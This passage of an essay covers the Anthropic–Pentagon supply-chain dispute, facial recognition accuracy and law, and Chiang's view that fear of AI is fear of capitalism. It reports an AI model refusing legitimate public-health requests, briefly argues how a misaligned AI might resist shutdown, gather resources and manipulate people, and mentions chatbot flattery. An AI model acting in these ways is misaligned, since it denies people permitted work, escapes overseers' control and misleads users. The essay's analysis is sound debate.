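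Wittes suggested limiting the prohibition to covert, bulk collection of data about Americans without a warrant or other legal process, and letting Claude analyse data that the government already held. This would be clearer, but it would allow much of what worried Amodei. In Amodei's example, the government can legally buy the records without AI, and AI adds the ability to assemble them. Under Wittes's rule, officials could buy the records without Claude's help and then ask Claude to assemble them.

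### The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic

The Pentagon also objected to Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department, and later accused it of trying to seize such power over military operations. He admired Claude and presumably would have accepted the same model from a supplier that imposed no conditions, so his objection was also institutional, but to the supplier rather than the deployer.

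One serious objection to companies refusing military work is that voters can remove a president who misuses the army but can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of AI that the military depends on. For example, a commander might build a plan around Claude and then find that Anthropic's lawyers interpret the contract differently.

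The Pentagon had some evidence for its concern. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from an American public health agency, though Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Michael also said that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic told officials they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its prohibitions. If so, the comparison with a veto was partly fair. The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing media reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

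A supplier of AI can also have more influence than a supplier of simpler equipment. Anthropic can't alter a model it has already delivered, but the military will want newer versions, and Anthropic decides how to train each one. Objecting to this influence is a kind of amplification objection, in which the company is the institution that gains power.

None of this explains why the Pentagon needed to do more than buy from another company. Wittes thought a government that disliked Anthropic's conditions could use another product but should not try to destroy the company. Amodei had accepted that the Pentagon could choose other contractors.

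### The two court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to designations under each go to a different court, so judges in San Francisco and Washington both had to decide what the Pentagon had really objected to.

On 27 August 2026 Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. Lin didn't believe that officials feared sabotage, because they had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, kept negotiating after the designation, and later discussed working with the company on a newer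 model, Mythos. She concluded that they had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided the other case for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, was willing to assume that Anthropic had noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude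 had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI. The two courts could disagree about this partly because Anthropic refused the term and publicly explained its reasons in the same weeks.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate deception, which did not describe Anthropic's open enforcement of its own terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Her dissent is the strongest objection to the majority's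 reading, because if a supplier's reasons don't matter, it is hard to see how any AI company that trains its model to refuse certain requests could be sure of falling outside the definition.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

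### Should a company set the limits?

The law professor Gilad Abiri credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company has, but thinks the decision should never have been the company's. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), he argues that whether armies should use AI to identify bombing targets is a question for "legislatures, treaties, and democratic publics", and that the answer shouldn't depend on one chief executive's courage.

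Part of his argument concerns the "constitution" that Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe the values it wants Claude to have. The document encourages Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But Anthropic told *TIME* that it wouldn't necessarily train its military models on the same document. The limits in dispute were contract terms, which the Pentagon could reject.

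Abiri also thinks that companies abandon voluntary principles once they become inconvenient. Google's weapons pledge, which lasted less than seven years, supports him, as does the use of Claude in the American strikes on Iran in early 2026. According to Abiri, the military kept using Claude to help identify targets after Trump's ban because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove quickly. Claude ran inside the Maven platform, which grew out of the project that Google's employees had protested eight years earlier. They had predicted that the military would use such technology to help with lethal operations. Anthropic's two prohibitions didn't cover this use, so Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon in 2026, had been selling it something close to what Google's employees refused to build.

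The Pentagon could agree with much of Abiri's argument. It is a public institution under an elected president, and a contract allowing "any lawful use" leaves the limits to public law. The D.C. Circuit majority also wrote that the president and the secretary of war must balance the risks. But Abiri wants legislatures and the public to set limits that bind the government as well as the companies. Such a contract provides no limits where the law has none.

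That was Amodei's complaint about surveillance. If Congress banned the government from buying Americans' records in bulk without a warrant, the purchases in his example would be illegal, and Anthropic would have less need for its own prohibition. Until then, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit on that use, and that limit holds only while the Pentagon can't get an equally good model from someone else.

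## Does accurate facial recognition answer the objections to it?

As models improve, Anthropic's objection to domestic surveillance becomes stronger, while its main objection to autonomous weapons becomes weaker. Facial recognition shows both effects. It has become far more accurate since campaigners began to object to it, which has answered some of their complaints and strengthened others.

### How a tiny error rate produces many false alerts

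Face-matching software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the list for another photograph to produce a *similarity score*. If the score is above a chosen *threshold*, the system reports a match. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known tests of this software, points out that the score is not a probability. An officer who sees a score of 0.9 therefore can't conclude that the match is 90% likely to be right.

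A *false match* links photographs of two different people, and a *missed match* fails to link two photographs of the same person. A missed match may only mean that someone has to try again to unlock her phone, but a false match in a police search puts an innocent person on a list for further scrutiny, as NIST explained when it published its 2019 study. Raising the threshold, the similarity score required for a match, produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. The deployer sets the threshold "to implement a policy", according to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation on NIST's tests.

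The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) showed how much the choice of threshold matters when it used Amazon's software to compare members of Congress with a collection of police mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members to other people. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, although Amazon's instructions recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU answered that it was dangerous to sell a system that was inaccurate at its default setting.

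Searching a crowd multiplies the risk of a false match, because the system compares every passer-by with every photograph on the watchlist. If *f* is the chance of a false match in one comparison and the watchlist has *N* photographs, NIST gives a standard model in which an innocent passer-by avoids a false alert only if all *N* comparisons stay below the threshold. The chance of a false alert is therefore:

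1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 50 of them are on a watchlist of 10,000 people, and *f* is one in a million. Each person who isn't on the watchlist then has about a 1% chance of setting off an alert. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per comparison | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
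| False alerts | About 995 | About 10 |
| Wanted people found | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | About 4% | About 80% |

At the lower threshold, about 24 out of 25 alerts are wrong, even though the system errs only once in a million comparisons. The police could prevent most of these false alerts by raising the threshold and accepting that five more wanted people would walk past undetected. They could also cut the watchlist from 10,000 photographs to 1,000, which would reduce false alerts to about 100 even at the lower threshold. So an objection to the performance of live facial recognition is partly an objection to how the police have set it up.

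### From "Gender Shades" to the latest tests

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known evidence of bias in this field. In spring 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is male or female. They used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and labelled each by sex and by skin type on a scale from dermatology. The products were wrong between 20.8% and 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women, and at most 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men.

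The worst of these results was closer to random guessing, which would be wrong half the time, than to the results for white men. This did not show in the products' overall accuracy, which was between 88% and 94%. The gap was just as wide among the South African politicians, whose pictures were consistently good, so poor photographs were not the main explanation.

*Gender Shades* tested software that classifies a person's sex from a photograph, though people often cite it as a test of facial recognition. Software can get a woman's sex wrong and still correctly match two photographs of her. The study describes products from 2017, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Its lasting contribution was that developers and testers began reporting results for separate groups.

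NIST tests face matching itself, which has become far more accurate. The Federation of American Scientists reports that, as of March 2026, the best system for comparing two mugshots missed one correct match in 500 when set to allow one false match in a million. Grother says that a search "will succeed 100% of the time" if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, and the photographs are reasonably recent, unaltered and clear enough. He adds caveats, including for twins, covered faces and differences between demographic groups.

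Street cameras often fail to meet these conditions. Even at an airport-style kiosk, where people roughly face the camera, the leading mugshot system missed about one match in 30 instead of one in 500. A grainy picture of someone in a hood is much harder to match.

The gap between groups also remains, at least for false matches. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the ten best systems in March 2025 produced on average about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as many for women as for men. These ratios may be too high, because wrongly labelled photographs look like false matches and may be more common in some countries. The chief scientist of one leading company says the company finds a ratio of about 1.5 between racial groups in practice. Nobody has good figures for surveillance footage, where a false match does the most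 damage.

Developers may be able to close some of the gap. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* reports that NIST found undetectable differences in false matches in six suppliers' search systems in 2019, and argues that this would be impossible if bias were inherent in the technology. That is a fair answer to the claim that the problem can't be solved, but not all developers have solved it. The Federation of American Scientists found that between 2018 and 2026 some leading companies greatly reduced the gap, while at others it stayed the same or grew.

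The police can also recreate a gap in false match rates that developers have narrowed. In Grother's results for one algorithm, false matches between young men were far more common when both came from the same part of the world. So if a force's watchlist contains a disproportionate number of Black people, each Black passer-by faces more chances of a false match than a white one does. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that searches magnify these differences when the affected group is present both in the database and among the people checked against it.

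Recent police results are much better than the invented example. London's Metropolitan Police ran a trial in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026 with cameras fixed to lampposts and other street furniture. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force reported a single false alert, which, if this unverified count is right, means a false alert rate of about one in 470,000 people. That rate doesn't show how many wanted people the cameras missed, because officers can discover a false alert when they stop someone, but nobody notices a wanted person who walks past without triggering one.

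Someone who objected to live facial recognition only because it stopped innocent people should find the Croydon result impressive. Ordinary policing probably stops innocent people far more often than once for every 173 suspects it catches.

Greater accuracy does less to help people wrongly arrested after American police searched a database for a face from an old video or photograph. As of March 2026 there were at least nine documented cases. Police in Detroit held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, even though footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail because of a search based on a blurred, partly hidden face, with no other evidence to support the arrest. A better algorithm might have returned a different name, but officers this careless could have wrongly arrested that person too.

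### Does fixing bias make surveillance worse?

Some critics of facial recognition didn't want developers to fix its bias. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, Hassein (2017) asks "whose interests would truly be served" by software that reliably identifies Black people. Hassein, an American programmer who wants to abolish police and prisons, points out that Baltimore police used facial recognition to identify people who took part in the unrest after Freddie Gray's death in 2015. Software that recognised Black faces better would have helped the police identify more of those people.

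Hassein's objection is to the institution. He thinks policing is racist whatever tools it uses, and that effective facial recognition would amplify its power. He doesn't object to the technology in principle, since he also wants oppressed communities to take over such technologies and build their own.

In 2017, Hassein hoped that Black people could gain "some temporary advantages" from being hard for the software to recognise. He was thinking mainly of software that failed to detect dark-skinned faces at all. NIST now finds only small differences between groups in missed matches and much larger ones in false matches. Biased software therefore no longer does much to hide Black people from the police, but it does mistake them for one another, so leaving the bias in place would mostly expose more innocent people to arrest.

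Powles and Nissenbaum made a broader version of the argument in their 2018 article *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. They think that treating bias as a computing problem hides its social causes, and that fixing a system that works poorly on women of colour assists its designers in "perfecting vast instruments of surveillance and classification". This is an amplification objection. They also worry that debating bias distracts people from asking whether anyone should build the system. That criticism is aimed at other critics of AI, who may secure a technical improvement but lose the argument over whether the system should exist.

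Attempts to collect more varied photographs can also do harm. The AI Now Institute describes one effort that offered Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta five-dollar Starbucks gift cards for scans of their faces. Fair pay and proper consent would address that complaint, but not Hassein's objection.

Fixing bias will increase surveillance if bias is all that stops a police force from buying cameras, but if the force will use cameras anyway, leaving the bias in place just means more wrongful stops. British police used live facial recognition for years while critics complained of racial bias, so bias alone evidently didn't stop them. But the government now cites independent testing for bias when it explains why police can use the technology more widely, much as Powles and Nissenbaum feared.

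Hartzog and Selinger, in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, also from 2018, object mainly to what the technology lets governments do. They call it "the most uniquely dangerous surveillance mechanism ever invented". Their reasons are that people can't easily hide or change their faces, that governments already hold databases of named photographs, such as those on driving licences, that cameras are cheap and widespread, and that faces are central to people's social lives. These reasons all apply more strongly when the software works well, so this is an amplification objection too.

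They nevertheless want a ban for everyone, which looks more like the remedy for an in-principle objection. Hartzog helps explain why in a later article, *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, where he argues that even harmless uses get people accustomed to the technology and make mass surveillance harder to resist. On this view, someone who unlocks her phone with her face is helping to prepare the public for police cameras. This is the weakest step in the argument, because many of the estimated 131 million Americans who use facial recognition every day, mostly for purposes like unlocking a phone, could well accept it on their own phones while opposing it in cameras on the street.

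Stark (2019) makes the clearest in-principle objection in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*. He says the fundamental problem is that these systems "attach numerical values to the human face at all". He argues that measuring and sorting faces has long been a way of inventing racial categories and ranking people by them, so the technology would remain "irredeemably discriminatory" even if it mapped every face perfectly. He compares it to plutonium because he thinks the danger comes from its structure, not from anyone's intentions. Like plutonium, it might have a few tightly controlled uses, such as devices for people with impaired vision, which Stark mentions.

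A lower error rate can't refute Stark's argument, but the argument has other problems. It clearly applies to systems that classify faces by race, though a system that only checks whether two photographs show the same person never has to assign anyone to a race. Stark replies that measuring faces can't be separated from comparing and ranking, yet ranking photographs by how closely they resemble one suspect is not the same as ranking races. Fingerprint databases also turn bodies into numbers, and few people think that makes them irredeemably racist. Stark also predicts that facial recognition would push even a non-racist society towards racism, but he gives little direct evidence for this causal claim.

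### The case for regulated police use

Defenders of police facial recognition usually accept that it needs rules, but think its benefits are too great to give up. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) quotes the British home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, calling it the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. The suspects arrested in Croydon included people wanted for rape and kidnap. Police in New Delhi have used the technology to identify almost 3,000 missing children.

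These results are a strong reply to Stark, who thinks the benefits are small. A campaigner for a complete ban has to accept that police would catch some rapists later or not at all. The Metropolitan Police's claim that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% from the previous year is weaker evidence, since crime can fall for many reasons and the announcement does not compare Croydon with similar areas without cameras.

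A defender can also tell Hassein that Black Londoners are victims of crime as well as suspects, and that an accurate system spares them some wrongful stops. This will persuade people who think the police are flawed but useful, but not an abolitionist, who expects the police to do harm even when they stop the right person.

Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing in Britain, puts facial recognition in the tradition of fingerprints and DNA. He is confident that it will be safe with legal safeguards, independent oversight and "a real police officer making the final decision". The comparison holds for solving a crime after it has happened, but facial recognition can also scan half a million shoppers as they walk past, which police can't do with fingerprints.

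The officer's decision is also a limited safeguard. Grother's presentation describes software as far better than people at matching unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or short of time. An officer on the street can ask for identification, which helps more than looking at the photographs again, but she has to stop the person first.

### What the laws target

Lawmakers have tried several ways of limiting facial recognition, and each suits a different objection.

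| Law | Target | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's 2019 ban | One technology, when city agencies use it | Companies and federal agencies |
| Local approval laws | Any surveillance tool the police want | Whatever elected officials approve |
| EU AI Act | Live use by police in public places | The exceptions, and most later searches of recordings |

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to forbid its police and other departments to use facial recognition. Other cities followed, including Berkeley that October, according to Boing Boing's *Why we should ban facial recognition technology everywhere* (2019). The bans would stand however accurate the software became. That is consistent with an in-principle objection, but San Francisco's ban fits an amplification objection better, because it keeps a powerful tool from a particular deployer. The ban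 did not apply to companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon, according to Creative Good's *Facial recognition is already here*, and a city that thought face matching was wrong in itself would have had little reason to restrict only its own departments.

A ban on facial recognition does not cover licence plate readers, drones or phone tracking, which can also be used to follow people across a city. San Francisco's ban therefore also requires city departments to get approval from elected supervisors before they acquire other surveillance technology, and to explain publicly how they will use it. Oakland and several other American cities have similar rules. Since these laws apply to almost any surveillance tool, they suit people who distrust the police more than they distrust facial recognition.

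Approval laws depend on the officials who vote. A council that trusts its police may approve everything, which would do little to reassure a minority that distrusts them. The laws also depend on the police obeying them, and the police in New Orleans ignored their city's law on facial recognition for two years.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible places, but national governments can pass laws that allow three exceptions. Police may then use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to respond to an imminent threat to someone's life or a threatened terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand.

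The exceptions allow much of what supporters of regulated use want, while ruling out routine scanning for shoplifters. But cameras and software bought for a kidnapping case remain available afterwards, and a future parliament could add crimes to the list. The Act also has looser rules for searching recorded footage. Police who are barred from tracking a protester live might still identify her from a recording, if they can link the search to a crime. The Act does not apply to national security agencies.

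### Britain expands and regulates at once

Britain is outside the EU and has no specific law on police facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police plan to put fixed cameras in London's West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Big Brother Watch wanted the force to wait until Parliament legislated. In November the government promised a law, after a consultation it began in December 2025.

Under the government's plan, police must base each use of facial recognition on intelligence, keep it proportionate and test their software independently for bias. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says a new oversight body will monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases, the body could ask a court to stop a force using the technology. The biometrics commissioner supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards, according to EconoTimes'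 *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

Testing for bias addresses the performance objection, and a regulator with real powers would address part of the institutional one. The plan does less to address the amplification objection. Police could use the cameras when they believe wanted people might be in an area, which will nearly always be true on a busy day in the West End. The government has also spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that civil liberties groups have called the technology "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", and neither complaint depends on how accurate it is.

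In the government's own example from the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or registration rules. Police did not arrest the other 79, whom the software had presumably identified correctly. Many people will think it reasonable to check on sex offenders at a crowded festival, but the software would work just as accurately with a watchlist of people who had once been arrested at a protest.

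### American immigration enforcement

In the United States, immigration agents now use border facial recognition technology on the street. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people who are in the country illegally. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) describes agents using the technology to identify protesters and activists as well as migrants.

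Documents that became public in June 2026 show that ICE wants to share a similar tool with local police. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that more than a thousand agencies could get an app that checks a person's immigration status from their face. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) puts the number at more than 1,200 police departments in 32 states. Some local police already have access (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*).

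Critics have called the app flawed, and a false match could lead agents to detain or even deport an American citizen. Better software would reduce that danger, but it would also help agents find people who have lived in the country illegally for decades. Supporters of the deportations would count that as a benefit. If an opponent complains only about errors, ICE could answer her complaint by improving the software, even though her main objection is to what ICE does when it has the right person.

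Sharing the app gives ICE more power, largely regardless of how accurate the app is. The agency has a limited number of agents, but any traffic stop by a participating department could become an immigration check. San Francisco's ban would keep the city's own officers from using the app, but it would not stop federal agents from scanning people there.

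## Is fear of AI really fear of capitalism?

Many people who fear AI are thinking of private companies, and the American science fiction writer Ted Chiang says companies are what they should worry about. He argues that most fears of AI are really fears of how businesses will use it. He also thinks technology executives who fear superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost everything, are imagining a machine that behaves like their own companies. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

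### What Chiang argues

Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries. As it improves itself, it might decide to maximise its harvest by destroying civilisation and covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought this AI sounded like a technology start-up, which also tries to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors. He wrote that the AI lacked "insight", the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. Companies lack it too, in his view, because markets don't reward executives for using their own judgement about what is good. He concluded that Silicon Valley had created "a devil in their own image", and that people should worry instead about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

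In a 2021 interview with Ted Chiang, the journalist Ezra Klein said that many people expect a superintelligent AI to kill everyone, and asked what that worry reflected. According to the transcript in *Ted Chiang* (2022), Chiang replied that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He asked listeners to imagine a world run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thought people there would worry much less about new technology, since most of what people fear is that companies will use it to cut jobs and costs. Klein had asked about extinction, though, and these social programs would not reassure someone who expects AI to kill everyone.

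Chiang (2023), in *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, compared AI to a management consultancy. Managers who want to dismiss staff can hire consultants and say they are following expert advice. AI lets them say they are following the algorithm's recommendation, even though they commissioned it. This is an amplification objection, because Chiang's concern is that AI makes managers less answerable for their decisions. In a passage reprinted in Schneier (2023), *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, he argued that better AI wouldn't help, because even a perfectly obedient one could easily do as much harm as McKinsey has. Someone could build an AI that offered only socially responsible advice, but most companies would choose one that raised their share price.

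### What would change in Denmark?

Danish companies seek profits too, and could replace the same workers with the same software. Chiang's thought experiment mainly changes what happens to those workers afterwards. It therefore separates the fear of losing one's job from the fear of losing one's income and health care, but since Denmark is a capitalist country, it doesn't really separate AI from capitalism. Chiang later said his target was the growing concentration of wealth, which "may or may not be an intrinsic property of capitalism" (quoted in Pennington, 2023).

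By 2023 Chiang was warier of this kind of thought experiment. He wrote that nobody can evaluate AI by imagining how helpful it would be in a world with a basic income, because today it helps the owners of capital against workers. The two positions are compatible. Imagining the software in Denmark helps a worker find out what she objects to, but if she lives in Ohio, she may still have good reason to oppose it.

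The idea is much older than AI. Walter (2026), in *The problem is not AI*, quotes Karl Marx's complaint that workers took a long time to distinguish "between machinery and its employment by capital". Marx was criticising the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. Chiang thinks the Luddites had already made the distinction. He says they left a machine alone if its owner paid his workers well. If so, that is good evidence that they objected to the employers rather than the machines.

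Some socialists reject the distinction between objecting to AI and objecting to the institutions that deploy it. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) calls AI itself "a machine for shifting income and power from labor to capital". It argues that workers earn money from what they know, and that investors fund AI to make that knowledge cheap. The investors' purpose matters less than this suggests, because a translator whose customers switch to a free model from a public university loses as much income as one whose customers switch to ChatGPT. Changing who owns the AI would not bring back her work, although a safety net like Denmark's would soften the loss.

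Chiang's account works well for layoffs but less well for many of the other fears. The police cameras in Hong Kong belong to the state, and an army chose the targets in Gaza. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also suggests that "most" is too strong. When the experts each chose the three areas of risk that concerned them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power, and 21.6% dangerous capabilities. Of these, only the centralisation of power is plainly a worry about institutions, and governments can centralise power just as companies can. However, these are experts' concerns, and the categories don't show whom the experts would blame for a cyberattack.

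A defender of Chiang could reply that arms manufacturers and software companies profit from these dangers too. But if any harm involving a profitable company counts as capitalism's fault, the claim can't be wrong and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds the same weakness in the argument that human frailty is the real source of danger from AI. If every bad decision about technology counts as frailty, the argument is true but uninformative.

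### Is superintelligence a portrait of Silicon Valley?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang's first essay in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that companies resemble the AI in Musk's story. Evolution favours whatever reproduces and markets favour whatever makes money, without regard for most of what people value, and a superintelligent AI might be another process of this kind. But he argued that the resemblance doesn't show that such an AI is imaginary. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and it would be strange to conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that people will never build their own.

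Alexander was also suspicious of explaining the fear as projection. He described amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she is projecting her own feelings onto him, and are then shocked to learn that he is abusing the children. He also pointed out that the worry started with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, rather than in Silicon Valley. Technology billionaires took it up later. Many Hollywood celebrities talk about global warming, but Hollywood's bad behaviour is not evidence about the climate.

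In *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström summarised Chiang as saying that capitalism exists and superintelligent AI doesn't, so only capitalism is a real danger. He called this conclusion a non sequitur. Even if capitalism already behaves like a machine with the wrong goal, an actual machine with the wrong goal could still be dangerous.

Häggström and Alexander are right, and the comparison with companies counts against Chiang's conclusion. Chiang found it odd that an AI clever enough to outwit humanity would never ask whether covering the planet in strawberries was a good idea. But by his own account, companies full of intelligent people don't ask such questions. Alexander gives the example of Facebook, where employees know that people value offline friendships but the company has no incentive to act on this. If intelligent staff don't guarantee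 that a company has sensible goals, intelligence may not guarantee that a machine has them either.

Chiang also argued that superintelligence is too vague an idea to support any prediction. A superintelligence could just as well be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems. The usual answer is that very different goals can lead to similar behaviour. As Swoboda and colleagues explain, almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running and acquires more resources. The mathematician could prove more theorems with more computers, and none if someone turned it off. This reasoning doesn't show that any particular AI will be dangerous, since its designers might succeed in limiting its goals. But it applies to AI built anywhere, so a comparison with start-up culture doesn't answer it.

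The idea of projection is more useful for judging testimony than for judging arguments. If Musk finds a ruthless AI easy to imagine because he runs his companies ruthlessly, his confidence adds little to the case for worrying, but that doesn't affect whether the arguments he mentions are sound.

### How a company differs from a misaligned AI

Chiang remained unconvinced in 2023 that AI would develop its own goals and stop people from turning it off, according to an extract in *Link tags*. He wrote that capitalism was the machine that would do that. An economic system is hard to turn off, but companies close all the time, partly because they are slow, need staff and have to obey the law.

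Suppose a company decided to cover a county with strawberry fields. It would have to buy farms, hire pickers and apply for permits, which would take years, and the neighbours would notice. A misaligned AI could plan much faster than a board of directors and run many copies of itself at once. In the most extreme scenario, it would also redesign itself repeatedly, becoming more capable each time, and far surpass people in a relatively short time. Planting the strawberries would still take time, but people might already have lost the chance to stop the AI.

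The company also depends on people who can refuse, as Google's employees did over Project Maven. An AI depends on people too, since they supply its electricity and make its chips. Swoboda and colleagues describe an argument by Blake Richards and others that a superintelligent AI would want to preserve humanity because it would need people, much as people need plants that produce oxygen. It could do without humans only in a fully automated economy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that it might make money on financial markets and manipulate people into helping. It would then still need workers, but they might not know what they were working for.

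Chiang worries about layoffs. Every time a company replaces workers with AI to save on wages, it also leaves fewer people who could stop a misaligned system by refusing to cooperate. So someone who dismisses superintelligence and someone who fears it could both have reason to object to the same layoffs.

The law also works better against companies than against AI. A court can fine a company, break it up, or send its directors to prison. These threats work because companies are run for profit and directors want to stay out of prison. A fine would deter an AI only if the AI cared about money. Courts can punish an AI's developer, which gives developers a reason to be careful, but that would be little help once a system had escaped control. Chiang is right that large companies often avoid regulation, but a government that wanted to break up Google could start with an antitrust suit.

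The two dangers can also combine. A company racing its competitors might release an AI without testing it properly. If the AI were misaligned, the profit motive would help explain why nobody found the fault in time. A public laboratory might have tested for longer, but if it had made the same technical mistake and missed it, its AI would have been misaligned too.

### Schneier and Sanders sort the problems

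In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders returned to Chiang's remark about capitalism in an essay on Schneier on Security. The essay says an AI has a technological problem if it mixes up facts, misses the context or falls for stupid tricks. It treats whether AI benefits people broadly, who pays for its electricity, and whether it takes content from publishers as questions about incentives under capitalism. Schneier was blunter in an interview for *Most AI Problems Are Really Capitalism Problems* (2026), saying that a lot of people's problems with AI "are actually not AI problems".

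The essay groups its example of a doctor's AI assistant with fears about capitalism, because managers would decide whether the assistant led to longer appointments or to layoffs. But managers can lay doctors off only if the assistant is good enough for the remaining doctors to see many more patients, so a poor assistant would protect doctors' jobs. The technology therefore matters more than the essay suggests, and improving it could make the problem with capitalism worse.

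Flattery is harder to classify. Schneier and Sanders list it among the technological problems, along with chatbots' habit of answering confidently when they lack the knowledge. Yet they say both persist because developers choose to train models that please users, which sounds like a problem with incentives. They also say AI has become better at using websites and email, and at staying within its guardrails, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic made this a priority. If companies' priorities decide which faults get fixed, any remaining fault could count as a capitalism problem.

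One test of whether an objection is to AI or to capitalism is whether a developer with no interest in profit would produce a system with the same fault. A public university that trained a chatbot on users' ratings might also end up with one that flatters them, because people enjoy hearing that they are right. In that case the training method would cause the flattery, and the profit motive would give a company a reason not to fix it. Fixing it would take both a better method and a developer willing to annoy some users.

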